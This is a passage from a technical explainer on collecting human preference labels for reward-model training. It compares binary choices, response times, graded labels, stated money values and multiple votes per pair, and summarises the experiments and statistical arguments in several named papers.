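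In the Pell Grant example, an annotator from a low-income family may be 95% sure that the second response is better. If they know that 75% of annotators prefer the first, they would expect to earn 81 cents for putting 75% on the first response and 32 cents for reporting their own view. A developer who wants the population vote share might find the 75% useful, but it measures what the annotator knows about other people, and the data would not record the annotator's own preference.

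Asking directly what 100 other people would say has the same effect. An annotator's confidence can differ from their prediction of other people's votes even when there is a right answer. Collins and colleagues describe a photograph for which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. All 100 people would name the first class, so the correct prediction is 100%, although each person is only 51% sure.

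The CIFAR-10S instructions nevertheless combined the two, so the dataset does not purely measure how sure each annotator was. The instructions asked annotators to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, and Collins and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this encourages more representative answers. Some annotators may therefore have been predicting votes, which would help explain why six of them could stand in for 51 voters.

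### What response time reveals

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when two options seem about equal. Timing annotators' choices could therefore show how strong their preferences are without asking them an extra question.

The drift-diffusion model, from psychology, gives one account of why. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with a steady drift towards the better option. The person chooses when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. A larger difference in value makes the drift faster, so the total reaches a limit sooner and is more likely to reach the right one. In a simple version of the model, the choice probability is exactly that of the Bradley-Terry model, and the average decision time is

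$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{2}{d}\tanh\frac{d}{2},$$

in units where an evenly matched pair takes 1 on average.

| Lead $d$ | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

A lead of 4 is hard to tell from a lead of 6 by votes alone. A hundred votes would include about two for the worse response at a lead of 4, and usually none at a lead of 6. But the average decision time is 31% shorter at the larger lead. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a general version of this result for reward models that are linear in the features of each option. As rewards grow, the error increases exponentially when only choices are used, but far more slowly when decision times are added.

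The encouraging experiments mostly used simulated times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used three datasets of real human choices and decision times. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then generated new choices and decision times from the fitted model while an algorithm searched for the person's favourite option. With the same total time to ask questions, the algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used decision times. This is close to a best case, because the simulated data came from the same model that the algorithm assumed.

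In the same experiments, a version of the active learning algorithm that prioritized closely matched pairs did worse than one that did not. Close pairs take longer to answer, so fewer fit into the budget, and the algorithm cannot identify them reliably until it has learned something about the person.

Sawarni and colleagues used images and prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of images generated from text. They simulated both the choices and the response times, using an existing reward model in place of a person's real preferences. The error again fell when they added the response times.

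Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried real response times on text. Their method does not assume an exact formula for decision time. It compares times only within a group, such as the answers of one annotator, so a generally slow person does not appear to have weak preferences. Suppose an annotator makes two choices, the first faster than the second. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the leads that the reward model predicts for the two chosen responses. Training then maximises

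$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The first factor is largest when $d_1$ is well above both $d_2$ and zero, so training gives the faster choice a larger margin. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the slower choice. With only one choice in the group, the method reduces to standard training.

In simulations, this method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. The test on real text used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged chatbot responses, with four annotations per pair. Response time was not a useful signal there. Kaufmann and colleagues also used the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators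 instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the timings failed because the crowdworkers also rated several qualities of each response and wrote justifications, which lengthened the recorded times. A simpler task might give cleaner data, but reading time would still be a problem. In the worked example, a 10% longer text adds 12 seconds of reading, more than the whole decision takes. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks, the time people need to take in the options may depend on the text. Their method tolerates small errors in estimating that time, but differences in reading time could easily cause large ones. Inattention adds another error, because a crowdworker who clicks without reading looks like someone with a very strong preference.

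### Asking which pair is easier

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two pairs of responses at once. The annotator says which pair is easier to tell apart, then which response in that pair is better. If the easier pair has the larger difference in score, the two answers imply that the preferred response beats its alternative by more than the difference between the other two responses, whichever of those is better. The annotator doesn't have to put a number on a preference or judge the harder pair.

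Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, particularly in classical control, where an algorithm learns to move a simple physical system. Annotators in these tasks compare short stretches of movement.

*DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot learning, tested whether people find bigger differences easier to see. The researchers set a target behaviour and asked participants which of two robot behaviours was closer to it, so that personal taste would not affect the answers. Participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but once the difference was large enough, every participant could tell every pair apart. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference. This supports using ease of comparison as a sign of the size of a difference, at least for visible movement.

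The question would take longer to answer for text, because the annotator has to read four responses. At 120 seconds per pair, reading takes four minutes, and the annotator could give two binary labels after the same reading. For long responses, it might be better to ask for both preferences and then which choice was easier, since the third answer would take only a few more seconds.

In text, ease is also a less reliable sign of importance. The spelling mistake in Whitfill and Slocum's example is easy to spot, while the dangerous medical advice may take a long time to notice. Measuring response time or asking about ease could therefore make the spelling correction look like the bigger improvement.

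## Asking one annotator how much better a response is

A more direct way to learn the size of an improvement is to ask an annotator for it, either as a grade or as a value in money. In the worked example, adding a grade makes a label 8% more expensive, so it is worth the extra money if 100 graded labels improve a model only as much as 108 binary ones. However, a grade helps only if the training method can use it and annotators mean roughly the same thing by it.

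### Turning a grade into a loss

Let $d$ be the lead of the response that the annotator chose. With binary labels, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ for every pair, however strong the preference. Developers have changed this formula in several ways, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set side by side:

- A soft label $p$ replaces the 1 in the cross-entropy loss. Apple took this route for its language models. Four grades might become 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.
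- A margin $m$ goes inside the sigmoid, giving $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades in Llama 2.
- A weight $w$ multiplies the loss, giving $-w\log\sigma(d)$. The developers of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of graded comparisons, used weights of 3, 2 and 1.

The table shows how hard each loss pushes the lead up (its gradient) for the strongest and weakest of these grades. A negative number means the loss pushes the lead down.

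| Loss | Strongest grade, lead of 0 | Weakest grade, lead of 0 | Strongest grade, lead of 3 | Weakest grade, lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Of these four, only the soft label can reduce a lead. It treats the weakest grade as evidence that the two responses are close, and the lead settles at about 0.6. With a margin, a strong preference requires a larger lead. A weight makes a pair count for more in training but sets no target lead. The choice of loss therefore determines whether a grade is treated as a probability, a distance or an importance, which may not be what the annotators meant.

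The crudest way to use the grades is to discard the pairs with low ones. Liu and colleagues report that Meta did this for Llama 3, dropping pairs with the lower two of its four grades. Annotators had already read those pairs, so if they made up half the total, dropping them would double the cost of each usable label in the worked example, from 78 cents to $1.56.

### Learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have no principled way to pick the margins, weights or probabilities, and must pick them again whenever the scale changes. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a statistical method for predicting ordered categories such as star ratings. The reward model still gives each response a score, but a set of thresholds divides the possible leads into grades, and training learns the thresholds along with the scores. If $d$ is the first response's lead and $\zeta_k$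 is the threshold just above grade $k$, then

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - d).$$

A scale with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", has six thresholds. Suppose they are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first response leads by 2. The model predicts "significantly better" with a probability of 27%, "better" with 35%, "slightly better" with 20% and "about the same" with 11%. The three grades that favour the second response total about 8%. Training raises the probability of whichever grade the annotator gave. A "slightly better" label pulls the lead towards 1, the middle of its interval, while a "significantly better" label keeps pushing the lead up because its interval has no upper limit.

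The scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, because once the model places every pair in the right interval, doubling them all lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on large thresholds.

They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used RM-Bench and RewardBench to test whether each reward model gave the better of two responses a higher score. The table averages the results over the six combinations of model and dataset. "Symmetric" thresholds are mirror images around zero, so a slight preference for either response requires an equally large lead. The last row shows a related method that sums a penalty for every threshold on the wrong side of the lead.

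| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Best of the six losses in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 of 12 tests |
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Weight | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Learned thresholds, not symmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Penalty for every threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds did best on average, but each result comes from a single training run. Learned thresholds without the symmetry did worse than hand-picked margins and weights, so learning the thresholds can't by itself explain the advantage.

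None of these losses is the plain binary one, so the table doesn't show whether the grades were worth collecting. A separate test compares grades with binary labels for one language model trained on HelpSteer2. The model with symmetric thresholds ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, against 433 for the model trained on binary labels. Afsharrad and colleagues add that its mistakes were much milder, because it scored the worse response higher by 0.5 on average instead of 3.8. But those are raw scores, and the penalty on thresholds keeps scores small, so part of that difference may be due to scale.

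The thresholds also let the model predict grades. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For models trained with one of the older losses and given thresholds afterwards, the best figures were 16.1% and 48.7%. So training on the grades had changed the scores themselves.

Ranking accuracy seems to depend much less on exact grades. In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training grade up or down one level, except where the move would have taken it off the scale. The model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with the original grades. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to annotators' errors. It could equally mean that the model learns to rank mostly from the direction of the preference, which the shift usually doesn't change.

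### The theory of finer grades

Liu and colleagues use the soft-label loss and give a statistical argument for finer grades. The argument requires that labels average to the population vote share. They call this condition the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses could be far off, but they averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

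A finer scale lets each label fall closer to the vote share. Suppose the share is $v$ and annotators use only the two nearest values on the scale, $a$ below and $b$ above, in proportions that average to $v$. The variance of one label is then $(v-a)(b-v)$. The table gives this variance for a vote share of 0.75.

| Scale | Values annotators use | Variance of one label | Binary votes with the same precision |
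|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.188 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.063 | 3 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.013 | 15 |

Less noisy labels give a model less noise to overfit. Liu and colleagues make this precise with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can match pure noise. To calculate it, flip a coin for each of the $n$ training pairs, so that $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 or −1. Then find the model $h$ in the class whose losses line up best with the coin flips, and average over all possible flips and datasets:

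$$\text{Rad} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,\ell(z_i, d_{h,i})\right],$$

where $d_{h,i}$ is the lead that model $h$ predicts for pair $i$. If the complexity is high, some model in the class can match almost any pattern, so a low training loss is weak evidence about new pairs. A standard result bounds the gap: with high probability, the loss on new pairs exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity, plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

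A small example shows why grades help. With one training pair and two candidate models, one predicting a lead of 1 and the other a lead of −1, the complexity is half the gap between their losses. A binary label gives a gap of 1 whichever way the annotator votes, so the complexity is 0.5. A soft label of 0.75 gives a gap of 0.5, which lowers the complexity to 0.25.

The general proof relies on the loss being linear in the label. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, so replacing a noisy label with its average can lower the expected maximum but never raise it. A binary label is a noisier version of any graded label with the same mean, so any graded scale that meets the condition has a complexity no higher than that of binary labels.

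The theorem doesn't quantify the improvement, and labels from annotators who grade their own preferences may not meet its condition. In the Pell Grant example, six annotators call the first response "slightly better" and two call the second "much better". If those answers are scored as 0.75 and 0, the labels average 0.56, but the first response's vote share is 0.75. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.56 more precise. A developer who cares about strength of preference might prefer 0.56, but the theory is about the vote share.

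The low variances in the table also require annotators who set their own preference aside and estimate everyone else's. At a vote share of 0.75, a quarter of people prefer the second response and would give labels below 0.5 if they reported their own preference, but the lower two rows contain no such labels. Liu and colleagues suggest instructing annotators to estimate the population's preference in this way, by defining "slightly better" as a 75% share of the population.

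### A simulation of finer grades

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs of responses, using a large reward model in place of human graders. They set the vote share for each pair from the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. They then drew a label from the values nearest that share on a two-, three- or five-level scale. With these labels, they trained new reward models from two small language models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), repeating each run five times.

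| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact vote share | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy barely changed on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues used to test the models on data unlike their training set, three levels raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, and five levels added less than 1 point more. If the result holds for people, a developer could get most of the benefit by adding one option, "about the same".

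That assumption is uncertain. The labels met the theory's condition by construction, with as little noise as each scale allows. Liu and colleagues also divided the reward model's leads by about 6.7 before turning them into vote shares, because two real datasets contain many slight preferences. As a result, many shares fell between 0.6 and 0.7. But at a share of 0.65, a binary label favors the less preferred response 35% of the time, so a finer scale has a lot of noise to remove.

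The gain from finer labels also depends on the loss function. Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama test with hinge loss, which for a binary label falls to zero once the preferred response's score leads by a fixed amount. Their theorem also covers this loss, but RewardBench accuracy rose only from 75.8% with binary labels to 76.6% with five-level labels.

Another of their experiments suggests that discarding weak preferences is wasteful. They kept the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. As that share rose from zero to three quarters, the Llama model's RewardBench score rose from 76.6% to 77.5%, while the Gemma model's fell from 83.2% to 82.4%. Ties could therefore replace most of the clear choices with little or no loss of accuracy. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

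The soft-label loss has less support from experiments with human grades. It had the lowest average in the comparison by Afsharrad and colleagues, which used real annotators' grades. That comparison did not test the theory fairly, because the numbers assigned to the grades were not estimates of vote shares. But no experiment here shows that human grades average out to the vote share.

### Trade-offs that choices cannot settle

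Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on binary choices can always find the model a developer would most prefer, even with unlimited labels. They see this limit, rather than noise, as the main problem with binary labels.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives better medical advice and model B makes fewer spelling mistakes. A developer who runs a health service cares more about the advice, while one who runs a proofreading service cares more about the spelling. Both would choose A's response to the medical prompt and B's response to the spelling prompt, so they produce identical datasets. Any algorithm must then give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

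Grades only partly solve this problem. If both developers call both improvements "much better", their graded datasets are identical too. Grades show which improvement is larger only when the two fall into different categories, and even then they don't show how many small improvements are worth one large one.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how consistently people choose it, but the earlier comparison of a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice suggests that consistency is an unreliable measure of size. Whitfill and Slocum add that datasets usually contain one vote per pair, which is too few to estimate how often people prefer a response. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs.

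They also point out that the money values they collected don't follow the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. This is poor evidence against the model, because the curve describes how one person or population would choose within a given pair, not how the size of improvements varies from pair to pair.

The theorem matters only if training forces trade-offs between prompts, because a model that could give the best response to every prompt wouldn't need to prioritise. To check whether it does, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. They interpret this as DPO doing worse on some prompts in order to do better on others. Some of those losses could also have risen because the model generalised badly, which better information about priorities wouldn't fix.

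### Asking for a value in money

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would happily pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the annotator should prefer to keep the money. If $w$ is that amount, training minimises the squared error

$$\ell = (d - w)^2,$$

so the lead should grow in proportion to the stated value. The formula works for a reward model and, with DPO's definition of the lead, for training the chatbot directly. Whitfill and Slocum call the second version Cardinal DPO. With enough accurate values to cover every prompt and response, they prove that the reward-model version finds the most preferred model.

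Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave over 25,000 values for responses from two existing datasets. They earned about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. Some of the values look sensible. For example, an annotator gave 6.34 to a full answer about data structures when the alternative was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 to the better of two sound explanations of the term "nuclear family". However, the annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared pairs.

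The extra 6 to 10% of labelling time was only the annotators' impression, which Whitfill and Slocum call anecdotal. The conclusion about cost would still hold if the true increase were 25%. The question would then take 33 seconds per pair in the worked example, a quarter of the time a second annotator would need.

The values are more open to doubt, because no one actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments didn't differ greatly. Since only the ratios between values matter, overstatement does harm only if people overstate some kinds of improvement more than others. An annotator who has no use for a medical answer might still name a large sum because the subject sounds serious. Whitfill and Slocum also tried collecting values without using money, by setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking for the others in proportion.

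### Does training on values produce a better model?

In the first of three experiments, Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to judge whole models. Annotators chose a response to each prompt, put a value on it, and said which model they preferred overall. The researchers then checked whether each training method favoured that model.

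| | All 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal DPO (values) | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| DPO (choices) | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when the annotator liked the models equally. The methods usually agreed, and the whole advantage of using values comes from the 48 disagreements, where it gave 28 more correct answers. Values help when one large improvement outweighs two small ones, as expected from the theorem.

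This experiment is the best evidence for the method because people supplied both the values and the final verdicts. But some of them may have decided their verdicts by adding up the values they had just given, which would favour Cardinal DPO. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the size of the advantage may be partly due to luck.

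The second experiment trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on a large dataset, using a reward model in place of annotators. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two responses' scores, and DPO received only its sign. Cardinal DPO scored higher on that reward model after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that values would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. Their results support a reduction to a seventh at most, and only for labels without human noise. Annotators who agree on 67% of pairs give far noisier values. Still, if collecting values adds about 10% to the cost, even a small part of that advantage would cover it.

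The third experiment used the values given by human annotators to train the same chatbot. The table shows how often each method favoured the annotator's preferred response on held-out pairs, and how often the trained chatbot beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
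| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

These results fit the theory. Training on values didn't make the model right more often, but the model did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style. The differences are small, though, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. Both methods were close to chance over all pairs, and both chatbots lost to GPT-4 more than 94% of the time.

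The results also depended heavily on $\beta$, which controls how closely the chatbot stays to its starting point. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.1. At 0.01, Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%. At 0.25, both did so on only 34%, well below chance. Cardinal DPO kept its lead on the weighted measures at every setting, but a gap of 3 or 4 points is hard to interpret when changing $\beta$ can move accuracy by 31 points.

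### Annotators who use the scale differently

People use scales differently, which is a long-standing objection to both grades and values. One annotator calls most improvements "much better", while another rarely does. The problem is worse for pooled money values, because squared error gives large numbers more influence, so the annotators who name the largest sums would dominate training.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that a developer can divide each annotator's values by their standard deviation. If one person values three improvements at 1, 2 and 6 dollars and another at 10, 20 and 60, the two sets become identical. If an annotator's values are consistent, the division leaves the ranking of models unchanged because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. After the division, the pooled values formed a single peak with few extreme values, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign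 that the annotators' scales were compatible. However, five people with differently shaped scales could also produce a single peak.

The adjustment assumes that every annotator saw a similar mix of pairs. If one person judged mostly medical questions and another mostly spelling, their values should differ, and dividing by the standard deviation would erase a real difference in importance. Assigning pairs at random avoids this, provided each annotator labels enough of them. The five annotators here averaged about 5,000 values each. If each annotator labeled only 25 pairs, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 14% for normally distributed values, and by more if a few improvements are worth far more than the rest.

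Dividing by one number also can't correct a scale with a different shape, such as that of an annotator who never goes above 10 dollars. For grades, a developer could learn separate thresholds for each annotator, so that a generous grader's "much better" would need a smaller lead than a strict grader's. Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set of thresholds for everyone. Their noise test doesn't show whether one set is good enough, because it moved grades up and down at random, whereas a generous grader always errs in the same direction.

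## Asking several annotators about the same pair

Even a careful answer from one annotator describes only that person's preference. A developer has to collect votes from several people to find out how a population divides over a pair. The cost rises in proportion to the number of votes, but the accuracy of the vote share improves much more slowly.

### The sampling error of a vote share

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the population prefers the first response, and $K$ people drawn at random from that population each vote once. The vote share typically misses $p$ by its standard error,

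$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

Because $K$ is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many votes. The table assumes a true share of 0.7 and a cost of 72 cents per vote, as in the worked example.

| Votes on the pair | Standard error | Cost of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | $0.72 |
| 3 | 0.26 | $2.17 |
| 8 | 0.16 | $5.78 |
| 20 | 0.10 | $14.44 |
| 84 | 0.05 | $60.67 |

Eight votes usually show which response is more popular, but not by how much. If 70% of the population prefers one response, that response wins a majority of eight votes 81% of the time, loses 6% of the time, and ties otherwise. In the Pell Grant example, six of eight annotators preferred the first response. If they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the population share would run from 41% to 93%, so most of the population might still prefer the second response.

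Reducing the error to 0.05 on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about $607,000, compared with $7,222 for one vote per pair. The extra votes would reduce only random error. If low-income people rarely work as annotators, the estimates would still underrepresent their preferences.

### Dividing a budget between pairs and votes

A developer often needs only an average over many pairs, such as how often people prefer a new chatbot's responses to the old one's. Errors on individual pairs then partly cancel out, so the developer can choose whether to label more pairs or collect more votes on each.

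Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the true vote share between pairs, and let $\sigma_w^2$ be the average variance of a single vote within a pair, which is the average of $p(1-p)$. With $N$ pairs and $K$ votes on each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

Extra votes shrink only the second term, while extra pairs shrink both. But a new pair also costs something to prepare. If preparing a pair costs $c_{\text{pair}}$ and each vote costs $c_{\text{vote}}$, a budget $B$ pays for $N = B/(c_{\text{pair}} + K c_{\text{vote}})$ pairs. Substituting this gives

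$$V = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_{\text{pair}} + K c_{\text{vote}}\right)\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on $K$. One is $K c_{\text{vote}}\sigma_b^2$, which grows with $K$, and the other is $c_{\text{pair}}\sigma_w^2/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{pair}}}{c_{\text{vote}}}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

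Suppose a pair costs 50 cents to prepare and a vote costs 72 cents, with a variance of 0.16 within pairs and 0.04 between them. The formula gives about 1.7 votes per pair, so the developer should collect two. Small departures from the optimum matter little. Compared with two votes per pair, reaching the same precision would take a 5% larger budget with one vote and a 7% larger budget with three, but a 61% larger budget with eight.

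Fifty cents is a lot to spend on preparing a pair, though it could be realistic if people write the prompts. When a model generates everything for a hundredth of a cent, as in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the formula gives a value far below one, so the developer should take one vote on as many pairs as possible. With the variances above, a second vote is worth buying only if a pair costs more than 36 cents to prepare or the developer has run out of new prompts.

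The derivation treats all votes as independent, although each annotator usually labels many pairs. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyses four datasets of harmful language with this structure. In one of them, 262 people gave about 13,000 labels, or roughly 50 each. If an annotator always leans towards longer responses, for example, this affects every pair they label. When $M$ annotators share the work equally, their leanings add a term to the variance that can only be reduced by hiring more people. This term is $\sigma_a^2/M$, where $\sigma_a^2$ measures how much the leanings differ.

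### When each pair's own share matters

The formula does not apply when the developer wants the vote share of each pair. Errors on different pairs cannot cancel out, and a vote on one pair gives no information about the share on another. The error in each share depends only on $K$, so the developer has to choose $K$ for the accuracy it needs and then label as many pairs as the budget allows.

At the same costs, a $10,000 budget would cover about 5,150 pairs with two votes each, but every measured share would be 0, 0.5 or 1. With 84 votes per pair, the standard error would fall to 0.05 at a true share of 0.7, but the budget would cover only about 160 pairs.

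Training a reward model is usually closer to estimating an average over many similar pairs. One vote on each of a thousand pairs about paying for college can teach the model roughly how people divide on such questions. This works less well for unusual pairs, because the model has few similar ones to learn from.

### Comparing two models

Published recommendations range from one vote per item to more than 100, largely because researchers have wanted the votes for different purposes.

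A common practice is to collect several labels per item and take the majority. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove that when the goal is to identify the more accurate of two binary classifiers (models that sort items into two classes), it is better to spend the budget on labeling more items once each.

Suppose classifier A is right on 55% of the items where the two classifiers disagree, and each human label is right 80% of the time. A single label then favours A 53% of the time. The majority of three labels is right about 90% of the time, but still favours A only 54% of the time, so tripling the number of labels per item barely strengthens the evidence from each item. To pick A with 95% reliability, a developer would need about 750 labels on separate items, or about 1,290 labels if each item gets three.

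*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) had a similar aim but concluded that adding votes per item is often more effective than adding items. Pandita and colleagues simulated human votes and the answers of two models. Model A answered with the same probabilities as the humans, while model B's probabilities had random noise added. The simulations imitated five sets of real labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. For each combination of item count and votes per item, they ran 1,000 simulations to see whether a statistical test could detect that model A was better.

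The best number of votes per item depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full distributions by adding up the differences between the share of people and the share of model answers in each class. The table shows the smallest budget, among the round numbers tried, that gave a statistically significant result, and the best number of votes at that budget.

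| Labels imitated | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: votes per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: votes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 classes | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 classes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

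One or two votes per item were best for accuracy in four of the five cases, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. Total variation needed far more votes because it depends on each item's vote share.

The high numbers for total variation are a poor guide to designing a real test. With 120 votes per item, 1,000 labels cover only eight items, and in the last row of the table they cover just one. Such small tests work in the simulation because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real chatbot may be worse only on certain kinds of prompt, and eight prompts could easily miss them. The simulation also drew $K$ answers from each model, so part of the benefit of a larger $K$ may come from sampling the models more, which is cheap. Pandita and colleagues say they could not afford to check their results on newly collected data.

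Another of their simulations makes the case for many votes look weaker still, because 250 votes per item did hardly any better than one, even on total variation. The simulation imitated the toxicity labels, with 2,500 labels in total. With one vote per item, total variation is twice the error rate, so accuracy and total variation always agree, and model A scored better in 86% of runs. With ten votes per item, A scored better in 65% of runs on accuracy and 77% on total variation. With 250 votes on each of ten items, the figures were 23% and 87%. The accuracy figure is probably so low because the models often tie on ten items.

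*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used a similar simulation on seven datasets and found that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison more reproducible. However, the number depends on the method. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) resampled the data differently, and the number fell from 100 to 40 for two measures at a budget of 1,000 labels.

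### Training a classifier

Kadasi and Singh (2023), in *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process*, asked whether extra labels per item make a trained model more accurate. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of about 4,600 short language problems with 100 human labels each. In two of its three parts, annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two explanations better fits a story, which makes it the part most similar to a preference pair.

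Kadasi and Singh drew between 1 and 100 of the labels for each item, fine-tuned five language models on them, and repeated this with ten random draws. The gap between the best and worst accuracy averaged 10.6 and 17.7 percentage points on the two sentence datasets, but 3.1 points on the explanations. Accuracy often stopped rising well before 100 labels, and on the explanations two of the five models were most accurate with three labels per item.

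The difficulty of some items for the models also changed with the number of labels per item. As that number rose from 1 to 10, more than 60% of the items that changed category went from "ambiguous", meaning that the model's confidence in the right answer fluctuated during training, to "easy". Beyond 10 labels, that proportion did not rise much further.

The gains in accuracy probably overstate the benefit for training, because Kadasi and Singh drew the test labels in the same way as the training labels. With one label per item, the correct answer in the test was a single person's vote. If 70% of people choose the most popular answer to every item, even a model that always predicts that answer would score only about 70% on such a test. With 100 votes per item, the same model would score close to 100%. Some of the measured improvement must therefore come from less noisy test labels. The experiment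 also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether spending the same money on labeling new items would have helped more.

*Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) compared labelling new images with relabelling old ones under a fixed budget. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with errors added to the labels. Relabelling became more important as the labels got noisier. This fits the budget formula, in which a larger variance within items calls for more votes on each. But the noise came from mistakes, which repeated labels can correct, and not from real disagreement between people.

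### Recovering hidden classes

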